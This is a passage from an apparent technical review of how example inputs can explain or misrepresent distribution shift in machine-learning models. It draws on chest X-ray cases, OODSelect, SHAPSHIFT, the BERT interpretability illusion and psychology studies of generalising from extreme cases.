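| Target data | Models | Target inputs | Largest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,800 | 71,433 | 55,000 (77%) |
| Online comments | 710 | 52,823 | 25,000 (47%) |
| Tissue slides, one hospital | 944 | 146,722 | 60,000 (41%) |
| Photographs from another collection | 4,200 | 2,656 | 800 (30%) |
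| Tissue slides, another hospital | 944 | 129,838 | 35,000 (27%) |
| Wildlife camera images | 2,980 | 6,122 | 1,500 (25%) |
| Sketches of objects | 2,804 | 3,929 | 250 (6%) |

OODSelect needs inputs that weaker models tend to get right and stronger models tend to get wrong. These are not simply the inputs that models most often get wrong. If every model gets an image wrong, they all score zero on it, so the score can't fall as source accuracy rises. Salaudeen and colleagues found correlations near zero on the most misclassified inputs, and strong positive ones on random subsets.

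The examples OODSelect chooses also differ from the inputs that look most shifted. Choosing the target images furthest from the source images in CLIP's space often gave positive correlations and consistently missed the weak and negative ones that OODSelect found. Distance measures how unfamiliar an image is, but not whether a feature that predicted the right answer in the source data now predicts the wrong one.

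### What the average had hidden

The correlation between source and target accuracy was 0.86 on the full set of chest X-rays but −0.60 on the selected 77%. A hospital that chose the network with the best source accuracy would probably get a good result on average, but a worse one on most of the X-rays.

Both correlations can hold because a correlation measures how consistently accuracy falls, not how far. Overall accuracy rises only if a better model gains more than 3.3 points on the other 23% for each point it loses on the 77%.

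The size of a subset also overstates how many of its inputs show the reversal. Adding an input that every model gets right raises all the models' scores on the subset and hardly changes the correlation, so the 55,000 films could include many that make no difference. OODSelect's exemplars are informative as a set, and a reviewer would learn very little from one film.

Salaudeen and colleagues looked for what the selected films had in common. Unspecified pleural conditions, which affect the lining around the lungs, appeared in 68% of them, compared with 61% of the full target set. The mix of sex and race also differed. Among the wildlife images, the selected bobcat images included partly hidden animals and infrared shots, while the excluded ones included daylight shots of animals in the centre of the frame.

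Software that wrote descriptions of the subsets did less well. It suggested "extreme weather conditions" for the sketches, and the researchers say the approach gave inconsistent results.

Spurious correlations are a plausible cause, but wrong labels could produce the same pattern. If a film shows disease but is labelled disease-free, a network that reads it correctly is marked wrong, so better networks score worse on such films. A change in the labelling rule, like Mount Sinai's looser definition of pneumonia, would have a similar effect. Salaudeen and colleagues argue that their subsets don't just reflect general difficulty, because the most misclassified inputs behave differently. That comparison doesn't fully rule out wrong labels, and a radiologist would have to reread a sample of the selected films to settle the matter.

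The reversal also depends on which models are tested. It weakened when the researchers chose the subset using one family of network designs and tested another, though their conclusions held. General-purpose models that could label images without training on the source data showed strong positive correlations on the same subsets. But those models may have been trained on these images, so this is not good evidence that they avoid the problem.

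### The most confident errors

When there is only one model, an obvious choice is to show its worst mistakes. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) defines a silent failure as a wrong answer with a high confidence score, so nothing warns the doctor. The paper's tool, SF-Visuals, by default shows the two errors in which the classifier was most confident. It needs a correct label for every image it searches, but no other model unless the confidence score requires one.

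They built the tool because confidence scores had proved unreliable. They compared nine scores on skin lesions, chest X-rays, lung scans and microscope images. For each score, they removed the least confident cases one by one and averaged the error rate of the rest. With the simplest score, the probability of the chosen class, this average was 0.5% on skin lesions without a shift. On lesion subtypes missing from the source data, it was 49.3% with that score and at least 45.5% with every other score.

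Two images can't explain errors on that scale, so SF-Visuals also shows more ordinary images for comparison. It reduces the classifier's internal numbers to three dimensions, divides each class or hospital into nine clusters, and displays the image nearest the centre of each cluster. At one cancer centre, these images showed that some malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the source data, much like the source data's benign ones. The error gallery showed that the classifier had confidently called some of these lesions benign, possibly because of this resemblance.

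Chest X-rays were harder to interpret. The target X-rays looked blurrier, but Bungert and colleagues say it is difficult to learn more about particular diseases without a clinical expert.

The model's most confident errors may also be unlike most of the others. At the same cancer centre, most silent failures lay near the border between benign and malignant, where images are ambiguous, but the most confident ones can lie deep inside the wrong class. Bungert and colleagues suggest that one lesion misclassified this way was either a rare subtype or mislabelled.

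Mislabelled images will often appear near the top of such a gallery. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 images have the wrong label and a two-class model predicts the true class for 95% of images. It will appear to make about 590 errors, of which 95 are correct answers to mislabelled images. Many of those 95 answers will be confident, because the model is right. A reviewer should therefore have the labels checked before treating the top two images as the model's worst mistakes.

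### A direction from easy to hard

A few bad errors may have nothing in common. Error-group discovery looks for a shared pattern instead. Jain, Lawrence and colleagues (2022), in *Distilling Model Failures as Directions in Latent Space*, look for a direction that runs from inputs the model handles well to inputs it handles badly:

1. Run the model on labelled images that it did not see in training.
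2. Represent each image as a point in CLIP's space.
3. For each class, train a linear classifier to separate the images that the model got right from those it got wrong.
4. Rank the images by their signed distance from the boundary between the two groups.

The images at the two ends of the ranking show the easiest and hardest cases. CLIP puts sentences in the same space as images, so the method can also use the direction to choose a caption for each end. Before interpreting the images or captions, an analyst can check how well the linear classifier predicts errors on held-out images. If it does no better than chance, there is no simple pattern to explain.

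Jain and colleagues tested the method on photographs of celebrities, in which they had strengthened an existing link between age and sex. Most of the old people in the training data were men and most of the young people were women. Old women and young men made up 33% of the images used for evaluation but 89% of those the method flagged as likely errors. The method found these groups more consistently than a ranking by the model's confidence did.

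They also applied it to chest X-rays without fluid around the lungs. The model got 12.6% of these films wrong, and the method flagged 28.1% of them. Front-to-back films, which staff often take when a patient is too ill to stand, made up 38.2% of the films but 59.8% of those flagged. The published figures imply that the model was wrong on about 18% of front-to-back films and 9% of the others. The flagged films therefore pointed to a real weakness, which probably arose because the model associated front-to-back films with illness.

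But the model must have got at least 55% of the flagged films right, because the method flagged more than twice as many films as there were errors. Each exemplar resembles the model's errors, but the model may have got it right. The method also finds only the most prominent pattern in each class, and a class may have several.

An error group may be hard for the model even without a shift. To attribute the errors to the shift, the analyst would need the group's share and error rate in both data sets.

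### What people conclude from error groups

In *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested whether people shown such groups form correct beliefs about a model. They trained a network to detect objects in everyday photographs and chose five objects: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. Two methods, Domino and PlaneSpot, found groups of images with many errors by clustering on both image features and the model's mistakes. For comparison, a third set of groups contained random errors.

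The participants were 15 computer science students with some experience of machine learning. Each saw 12 groups of 20 images and described where the model did badly, without being told which method had produced each group. Three people saw each of the 60 groups, which gave 180 descriptions.

To check a description, the researchers searched for images that matched it, labelled up to 40 by hand and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted the description as correct if accuracy was more than 20 percentage points lower than on images of the object in general. They found at least 15 matching images for 136 of the descriptions.

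| Source of the images | Correct descriptions | Images that fitted the description, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |

Only Domino's advantage over random errors was statistically significant. Choosing groups with an algorithm can help, but about half of the descriptions based on PlaneSpot's groups were wrong, even though those groups seemed as coherent as Domino's.

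Coherence did not indicate whether a description was correct. Of the two algorithms' descriptions that fitted at least 15 of the 20 images, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all their descriptions. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select for errors. Suppose a model misses 30% of trains, whether or not there is snow. An algorithm could still gather 20 missed trains in snow, and anyone who saw them would think the snow caused the errors.

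People also disagreed about what they saw. All three viewers gave equivalent descriptions for only 25% of the algorithms' groups, including one they all described as "broccoli on pizza". For 30% of the groups, each viewer described something different.

The study was small, used familiar objects, and did not involve a distribution shift. A radiologist would know her images better than these students knew theirs, though she might have firmer expectations about what confuses a model. Several participants wanted to see more than the 20 images in the group. Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should look for examples that contradict a description as well as ones that support it. For the trains, a tool would show the ones in snow that the model detected.

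### Attributing a change to regions

A reviewer can't tell from a group of images how much of the overall change it accounts for. *SHAPSHIFT* (Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues, 2026) explains a change in a model's average prediction by dividing the data into regions with a decision tree, using simple questions such as whether a loan applicant has a job. The method, which needs no labels, then measures how changes in the answers affected the average prediction.

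Suppose a model gives upright films an average pneumonia probability of 5%, bedside films of patients up to 65 an average of 10%, and bedside films of older patients an average of 40%. After a move, two proportions change:

| Proportion | Old hospital | New hospital | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bedside films | 40% | 50% | +2.3 points |
| Patients over 65 among bedside films | 50% | 70% | +2.7 points |
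| Average prediction | 13% | 18% | +5.0 points |

If only the share of bedside films changed, the average would rise by 2.0 points. If the patients' ages had already changed, the same increase in bedside films would raise it by 2.6. The method averages the two to get 2.3. This is a *Shapley value*, the average effect of one change over all the orders in which the changes could happen. The Shapley values of all the changes always add up to the total change in the average.

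For models that aren't a single decision tree, the method may leave part of the change unexplained, because the average prediction within a region can change too. With a forest, the method uses the tree that leaves the least unexplained. With a neural network, it grows a new tree. In tests on 250 shifts between American states and years in census data, the unexplained part averaged less than 6%.

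In one example, a forest of 100 trees predicted whether breast tumours were malignant. The average prediction fell by 25.3 points after January 1989. The best tree left only 0.4% of this fall unexplained, and the worst left 31.2%. In the best tree, most of the fall came from an increase in cases with low scores for one feature of the cell nuclei. The 0.4% may understate how much that tree failed to explain, because increases in some regions can cancel decreases in others, and choosing the best of 100 trees may favour trees where this happens.

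A region gives the reviewer a rule she can apply to new inputs, the region's share of the data before and after the shift, and its contribution to the total. No page of exemplars contains all three. She can still look at individual inputs, and a random sample from the region would show her typical inputs rather than extreme ones. But the tree needs named features, such as age or income, which raw images lack.

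A model's average prediction can also change while its accuracy stays the same. It might rise, for example, because more patients are ill. Bewley and colleagues note that their method can explain a change in the average of any single number computed from the data. If that number were 1 for each wrong answer and 0 for each right one, the method would attribute a loss of accuracy to regions, but the analyst would need target labels.

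In *Entropic Projection Alignment*, Amoukou, Albini and colleagues (2026) estimate the loss of accuracy without target labels. They reweight the labelled source data until each feature, and the model's predictions, have nearly the same distribution as in the target data. Of the many sets of weights that would do this, they choose the one that changes the source data least. They use the model's error on the reweighted data as the estimate. This method avoids estimating the full density ratio.

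The method was tested on 292 shifts, each made by splitting a table of records on one feature. It detected 76.5% of the shifts that raised the model's error and gave false alarms on 5.6% of those that didn't. Weights from a domain classifier detected about as many, 75.7%, but gave false alarms on 17.1%. On shifts between states and years in census data, the method detected 97.8%, but the error rose in all of those shifts, so a method that always raised an alarm would have scored 100%.

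To explain a shift, Amoukou and colleagues reweight the source data on different sets of features and choose the smallest set that brings the source data about as close to the target data as any other set does. In one band of the single-feature shifts, this method picked the right feature 71% of the time, compared with 60% for the best rival. It returns a list of features rather than regions of the data. A reviewer might learn that age and type of film changed, but not that the new patients are mostly old people with bedside films.

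The error estimate can miss such combinations too. Suppose that at both hospitals half of the patients are old and half of the films are bedside films, but old patients have mostly upright films at the first hospital and bedside films at the second. Each feature has the same distribution at both hospitals, so unless the model's predictions change, the weights stay equal and the estimated loss of accuracy is zero.

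## How a few extreme examples misrepresent a shift

A reviewer who looks at the ten highest-scoring inputs out of 10,000 sees only 0.1% of the data, and those inputs are the least like the rest. Even when every score is exact, they can make a shift look much larger than it is or hide most of it. Scoring errors and features unrelated to the task add to the problem.

### Exaggeration

In the earlier example, brightness readings move from N(0,1) at the old hospital to N(1,1) at the new one, so the average rises by 1. In a batch of 10,000 new films, however, the ten with the highest density ratios have an average reading of about 4.4. Fewer than one in 100,000 films at the old hospital are that bright, so a reviewer who takes the ten films as a fair sample will greatly overestimate how different the new machine is.

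A larger batch also makes the shift look bigger. The top ten examples average about 3.6 in a batch of 1,000 and about 5.5 in a batch of a million, although the shift is the same in both.

Extreme examples misrepresent small shifts the most. If the average had moved by only 0.1, a perfect domain classifier would still put the brightest films first, and the top ten would average about 3.5. A page of films at 3.5 looks much like a page at 4.4, even though the shift behind the second is ten times as large. On both pages, the reviewer mostly notices the ordinary spread of the readings, which was there before the shift.

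Also showing examples from the other end of the ranking can exaggerate the shift further. The ten old films that look most typical of the old hospital have an average reading of about −3.4, so the two groups differ by 7.7, nearly eight times the true shift. Comparing the ten brightest new films with the ten brightest old ones would be fairer. Those old films average about 3.4, and the difference is 1, which matches the true shift.

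### Concealment

Now suppose 98% of the new films follow N(0.5,1) and the other 2% have readings close to 6, perhaps because one machine is faulty. A batch of 10,000 contains about 200 films from the faulty machine. The brightest of the remaining 9,800 will usually have a reading of about 4.4. The 50 brightest films in the batch will therefore all come from the faulty machine, and so will nearly all of the next 150.

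The average reading has gone up by 0.61. The faulty machine contributes 0.02 × 6 = 0.12 of that, and the slight brightening of all the other films contributes 0.98 × 0.5 = 0.49, or about four fifths. The films at the top of the ranking are even less representative of the shift when it is measured by the proportion of films instead of by brightness. The total variation distance between the two hospitals is about 0.21, and the faulty machine accounts for 0.02 of it.

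Even if a reviewer studied the top 50 films carefully, described them correctly and had the machine repaired, the average would still be 0.5 higher than at the old hospital. A reviewer who looked only at those films would miss this shift in the average. Salaudeen and colleagues found the opposite problem, in which an average hid large subsets of the data.

### Selection on noise

Real scores contain errors, and an input is more likely to reach the top of the ranking if its error happens to be positive. Suppose that each estimated score is the true score plus independent noise, that both are normally distributed, and that both have a variance of 1. The estimated scores then have a standard deviation of √2, and the top ten of 10,000 lie about 4.7 above the average. On average, half of that excess is real and half is noise. In general, the noise makes up

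(variance of the noise) / (variance of the true scores + variance of the noise)

of the apparent excess. If nothing has changed, the true scores don't vary at all and the whole excess is noise.

With equal variances, the true scores of the chosen inputs are about 2.4 above the average, and about 90 of the 10,000 inputs have true scores higher than that. The chosen inputs are still unusual, but much less so than their observed scores suggest, and most of the inputs with the highest true scores were not chosen.

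The formula also assumes equal noise everywhere. But estimated density ratios are usually least reliable at the top of the ranking, so noise may make up more of the excess there than the formula gives.

### Shortcuts

A domain classifier learns whatever separates the two data sets most easily, whether or not it is relevant to the task. Zech and colleagues trained a network to recognise which hospital a chest X-ray came from, and it was right about nearly every film from NIH and Mount Sinai. It had learned to detect, among other things, a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture and that shows nothing about the lungs.

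Invented figures show how completely such a mark can take over a ranking. Suppose that 95% of the new hospital's films have a mark in one corner, compared with 1% of the old hospital's, and that the mark is unrelated to the kind of film. It then multiplies the density ratio of a marked film by 95 and that of an unmarked film by about 0.05. Applied to the earlier table of upright, bedside and reversed films, this gives:

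| Kind of film | Ratio without the mark's effect | Marked film | Unmarked film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upright | 0.82 | 78 | 0.04 |
| Bedside | 1.25 | 119 | 0.06 |
| Reversed | 100 | 9,500 | 5 |

Marked upright films now rank above unmarked reversed ones, even though upright films have become less common and reversed ones were very rare before. If every new film had the mark and no old film did, all the new films would have an infinite ratio, and their order would depend on accidents of training.

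A mark like this may be harmful even though it shows nothing about the disease. A pneumonia model trained on both hospitals' films could improve its score by detecting the token, because pneumonia was much more common in the Mount Sinai data. An analyst can check by covering the corner of each film and rerunning both networks. If the domain classifier's accuracy falls sharply, the mark explains much of its ranking. If the pneumonia model's outputs also change, the mark is a problem for patients.

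### One neuron with three meanings

Researchers who study the inside of neural networks use top-ranked inputs in much the same way. To find out what a single neuron responds to, they look for the inputs that activate it most and ask what those have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) showed how this method can go wrong even when the top inputs have an obvious theme.

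BERT is a language model that turns a sentence into a list of 768 numbers, each the output of one neuron in its last layer. The researchers ran it on four collections of text, about 625,000 sentences in total, and ranked the sentences in each collection by the output of a chosen neuron. Neuron 221 seemed easy to interpret. Among questions from Quora, its top sentences were about the meanings of particular songs. Among passages from Wikipedia, however, they began with a date and described an event, such as an air battle or plans for a football stadium. In a collection of novels, they were about people taking things out of pockets and briefcases.

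The network and the ranking rule stayed the same, and only the pool of sentences changed. Anyone who saw just one collection would have formed a clear, confident and probably wrong idea of what the neuron does.

To find out how common this was, the researchers annotated sets of ten sentences, with two people annotating each set. The annotators knew which collection the sentences came from, but not whether they were top-ranked or randomly chosen. Some rankings used a random direction (an arbitrary weighted sum of the 768 numbers) instead of a single neuron.

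| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both annotators saw a pattern | Only one did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Top-ranked for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average. When a neuron's top ten sentences had a pattern, only about seven of them fitted it.

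The result for random directions is the most worrying for anyone who explains a shift with examples. The top sentences for these directions had a theme as often as those for real neurons, even though nobody chose the directions to mean anything. So a theme among the top-ranked inputs is weak evidence that the score measures that theme. In 15 of the 29 random sets, at least one annotator saw a pattern, which suggests that reviewers will often see a theme in inputs selected on noise.

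Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to annotators' mistakes and partly to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences close together in its 768-dimensional space tend to be about similar things, so those furthest in a given direction will probably resemble each other. The four collections occupy different regions of the space, so each has a different group of similar sentences furthest in that direction.

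Some directions did have a meaning beyond the extremes. For example, the word "quick" became steadily rarer among Quora questions as the output of neuron 275 rose. The researchers checked pairs of words and neurons for a steady rise or fall like this, and found one in 27.0% of pairs in the novels and 22.7% in the Wikipedia question-answering passages. Only 7.4% of pairs showed one in both data sets, and some of those rose in one and fell in the other. A pattern that holds along the whole ranking of one data set may therefore not hold in another.

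These results come from one model and small sets of sentences, though an informal look at two earlier layers suggested the same thing. The case of shift scores is closely similar, because a domain classifier also reduces a complicated input to one number. If the ten top-ranked films all show elderly patients with pacemakers, the classifier may be responding to pacemakers, to age, or to a setting on the cardiology ward's machine. Next month's top-ranked films might share a different theme even if the classifier stayed the same. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing an interpretation on several data sets, which an analyst could do with films from other months or departments.

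### How people generalise from a single case

Warning reviewers that the examples are atypical may do little to stop them from generalising. In an experiment that Hamill, Wilson and Nisbett published in 1980, people read a vivid story about somebody who abused the welfare system. According to Macmillan's *The Persuasive Power of Anecdotes*, the story made their attitudes to welfare less positive, whether or not they had been told that the person was atypical. If reviewers react in the same way, a page headed "most anomalous films" will still skew their view of the whole hospital.

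Reviewers may be especially inclined to misread examples with a high density ratio. In *Stereotypes*, Bordalo, Coffman and colleagues (2015) propose that people who judge a group recall only its most distinctive types. They call a type distinctive if it is much more common in the group than in a comparison group, which means that it has a high density ratio. They conclude that stereotypes are least accurate when the groups are similar, because the most distinctive types are then unlikely extremes. The two brightness examples fit this pattern, with a page at 3.5 for a shift of 0.1. A domain classifier's top ten examples are already a stereotype of the new hospital, and the reviewer's memory may exaggerate it further.

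Comparing the groups side by side seems to contribute to the error. *Seeing What Is Representative* (Esponda, Oprea and Yuksel, 2023) reports experiments in which people treated evidence about a member of a group as more representative of that group, relative to another, than it was. The bias disappeared when the researchers prevented them from contrasting the groups. But reviewers need a contrast to see what has changed. The contrast may help them find the difference while misleading them about its size, in which case a page of examples should give the size as a number.

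The order of the examples also matters. In *The First-Member Heuristic*, Steinmetz, Toure-Tillery and Fishbach found across seven studies with 1,929 participants that people expect a group to perform more like its first member than like its other members, even when the order is arbitrary. A page sorted by shift score puts the most extreme input first.

The way examples are grouped also affects how people judge the whole set. *The Will Rogers Illusion in Judgments About Social Groups* (1993) reports that people estimated a higher mean for 12 scores when the scores were split into the three highest and the nine lowest than when they were split into the nine highest and the three lowest. This could happen if people averaged the two group means without allowing for the groups' sizes. For the scores 1 to 12, whose mean is 6.5, that would give 8 for the first split and 5 for the second.

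A reviewer could make the same mistake with a page that shows extreme films in one panel and random films in another. In the first brightness example, the panels average 4.4 and 1, so a reviewer who weighted them equally would estimate the new hospital's average at 2.7. The illusion reversed when people judged the overall mean before the group means. An analyst could therefore show the random films first and ask for an overall impression before revealing the extremes, but the reviewer may then underestimate the change because of the reversed illusion.

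These studies all tested judgements of people or scores, and none used radiologists or X-rays. An expert who looks at X-rays all day might generalise more carefully, but she would also have less reason to doubt her impression. The errors in these studies all go in the same direction as the exaggeration that a ranked gallery already creates.

### What a random sample misses

Extreme examples are still useful because they are quick to read and can reveal a rare but serious novelty that a random sample would probably miss.

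Suppose a reviewer looks at 20 random films and sees no sign of the faulty machine. She can conclude with 95% confidence only that a feature absent from all 20 affects less than about 14% of the data, because a sample of 20 would still miss a feature affecting 14% about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). The faulty machine produces 2% of the films, so two out of three such samples would contain none of them. She would need to look at about 150 random films to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, whereas the ranking puts one in first place. For a fault that affects 1% of films, she would need to look at about 300.

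At Mount Sinai's prevalence, about 34 of the 100 reversed films in the earlier example would show pneumonia. If the model missed it every time, a reviewer who saw one of those films on the first day could prevent dozens of mistakes, and her wrong impression of the other 99% would hardly matter.

The advantage depends on the classifier having learned to recognise what is new. In a batch of 100 films, two would come from the faulty machine, and if half the batch is used for training, the classifier might train on only one of them. Random sampling needs no training, and its chance of including a changed film doesn't depend on whether any image features can detect the change.

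In the example of the faulty machine, a reviewer who looks only at the top 50 films will miss the broad brightening, while 20 random films will probably include none from the machine. A reviewer who has time for 30 films is therefore better off looking at some of each.

### Random inputs and fixed percentiles

Showing random target inputs beside the extreme ones corrects the exaggeration, provided that random source inputs are shown for comparison. In the first brightness example, if each page shows ten random films from each hospital, the new films are brighter by 1 on average, with a standard error of 0.45, and they are brighter on about 99% of pages. Ten films from each hospital are too few to show a subtle change reliably. If the true shift were 0.5, the old films would be brighter on about 13% of pages. A random sample also gives the reviewer a rough idea of how common a feature is.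 If six of 20 random films show it, the 95% confidence interval for its true share is 12% to 54%.

Choosing inputs at fixed percentiles of the shift score gives a more consistent picture of the shift than choosing them at random. The analyst uses the same classifier to rank the source and target inputs separately, then shows the inputs at the same percentiles of each ranking. In the brightness examples, the score rises with brightness, so its percentiles are also percentiles of brightness.

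| Position in the ranking | Old hospital | New hospital, every reading up by 1 | New hospital with the faulty machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | −1.28 | −0.28 | −0.77 |
| 50th percentile | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| 90th percentile | 1.28 | 2.28 | 1.89 |
| 99th percentile | 2.33 | 3.33 | 6.00 |

When every reading has gone up by 1, each row shows a difference of 1, and the reviewer can see that the whole distribution has moved. With the faulty machine, the first three rows differ from the old hospital's by 0.5 to 0.6, and only the last shows the cluster near 6, which a page that stopped at the 90th percentile would have left out. The choice of percentiles therefore determines how rare a new kind of reading can be and still appear on the page.

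An X-ray with the median score may be unusual in every other way. Showing several films around each percentile is safer than showing one, because the reviewer can see which features vary among films with similar scores. Percentiles also help little when most inputs have nearly the same score, as in the example of the missing zeros.

### Clusters with their shares

An analyst can keep a rare kind of input from taking up most of the examples by clustering all the inputs from both data sets and showing one real input from each cluster, along with the cluster's share of the source data and of the target data. Choosing several inputs as a set, as MMD-critic does, also avoids duplicates, but without the shares a reviewer will still tend to give each example equal weight.

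The page would show one picture each of an upright, a bedside and a reversed film, with each type's share of films at the old hospital and at the new one. A reviewer could then calculate both the ratio of the two shares and the difference between them, without knowing which the analyst would have used to rank the films.

The clusters have to cover all the data. If an analyst clustered only the top 50 films in the faulty-machine example, every cluster would contain only films from that machine. Clustering all the films would put the others in a large group with a typical reading of about 0.5, which the reviewer could compare with the old hospital's 0. But if the analyst uses too few clusters, or image features that barely change when a film is reversed, the reversed films will be hidden in one of the larger groups.

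When the groups that matter are known in advance, it is worth reporting each one separately, as with the women in the income records. Stein and colleagues make the same point with online comments, using a method that searches for words that turn harmless comments into toxic ones. After a small alteration to the source data, the method added "shooter" and "stupid" to a harmless remark about medicine, which made it toxic but also changed its subject to violence. A few striking words like these can be a poor explanation of the group they come from. Choosing explanations that work for the worst-served group made the explanations up to 42% more robust to such alterations.

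### Scoring the chosen inputs again

Held-out scoring stops an input from raising its own score, but the top-ranked inputs are still selected partly on noise. The classifier makes mistakes on inputs it never trained on, and mistakes that raise an input's score also raise its rank.

To remove this selection bias, the analyst needs a score that wasn't used to choose the inputs. She can train a second domain classifier on separate data and use it to rescore them. In the example where noise and true scores have equal variance, the ten chosen inputs averaged 4.7 above the mean by the first classifier. By the second, they would average about 2.4 above it, which is the real part of the excess.

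The correlation between the two classifiers' scores can also show how noisy the whole ranking is. If the classifiers' errors are independent and equally large, this correlation equals the share of the apparent excess that is real. A correlation of 0.5 means half the excess is noise, and 0.9 means a tenth is. If errors are larger at the top than elsewhere, the rescored top ten is a better guide.

Agreement between the classifiers doesn't rule out a shortcut, because both would learn to detect a token in the corner of the film and would give high scores to the same films.

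### Checking the description on fresh data

Reviewers usually summarize the examples in a sentence, and other people act on that summary. So the last remedy is to test the summary on inputs the reviewers didn't use to write it.

Suppose that the reviewer has seen the ten brightest films in the first example and writes, "The new films have readings above 4." On fresh data, this is true of about 0.13% of the new films and 0.003% of the old ones. The difference is real, since such films have become about 40 times as common, but the description is false of nearly every new film. If she had written, "The new films are usually brighter," an analyst could test this by drawing random pairs, one film from each hospital. The new film would be brighter in 76% of them, and fifty pairs would nearly always be enough to show that this isn't chance.

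The analyst should therefore report how often the description applies in each data set as well as how well it separates them, for the same reason that Kempf and colleagues kept frequency and accuracy apart when they compared chatbots. The test can also reveal that a description is based on noise, because such a description will fit new target films no better than new source films. It will reveal a shortcut only if the description mentions the shortcut. A description of tokens in the corner would pass easily, and a radiologist would know at once that the tokens had nothing to do with the patients. But a description of sicker patients might pass because the hospital that uses the tokens also has sicker patients.

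Fresh data from the same ward and week can repeat the quirks of the original batch. A harder test is to try the description on data from another month or department, as the three meanings of neuron 221 suggest. A description that fails there may still be correct for the original ward and week, which is worth knowing before retraining a model for the whole hospital.
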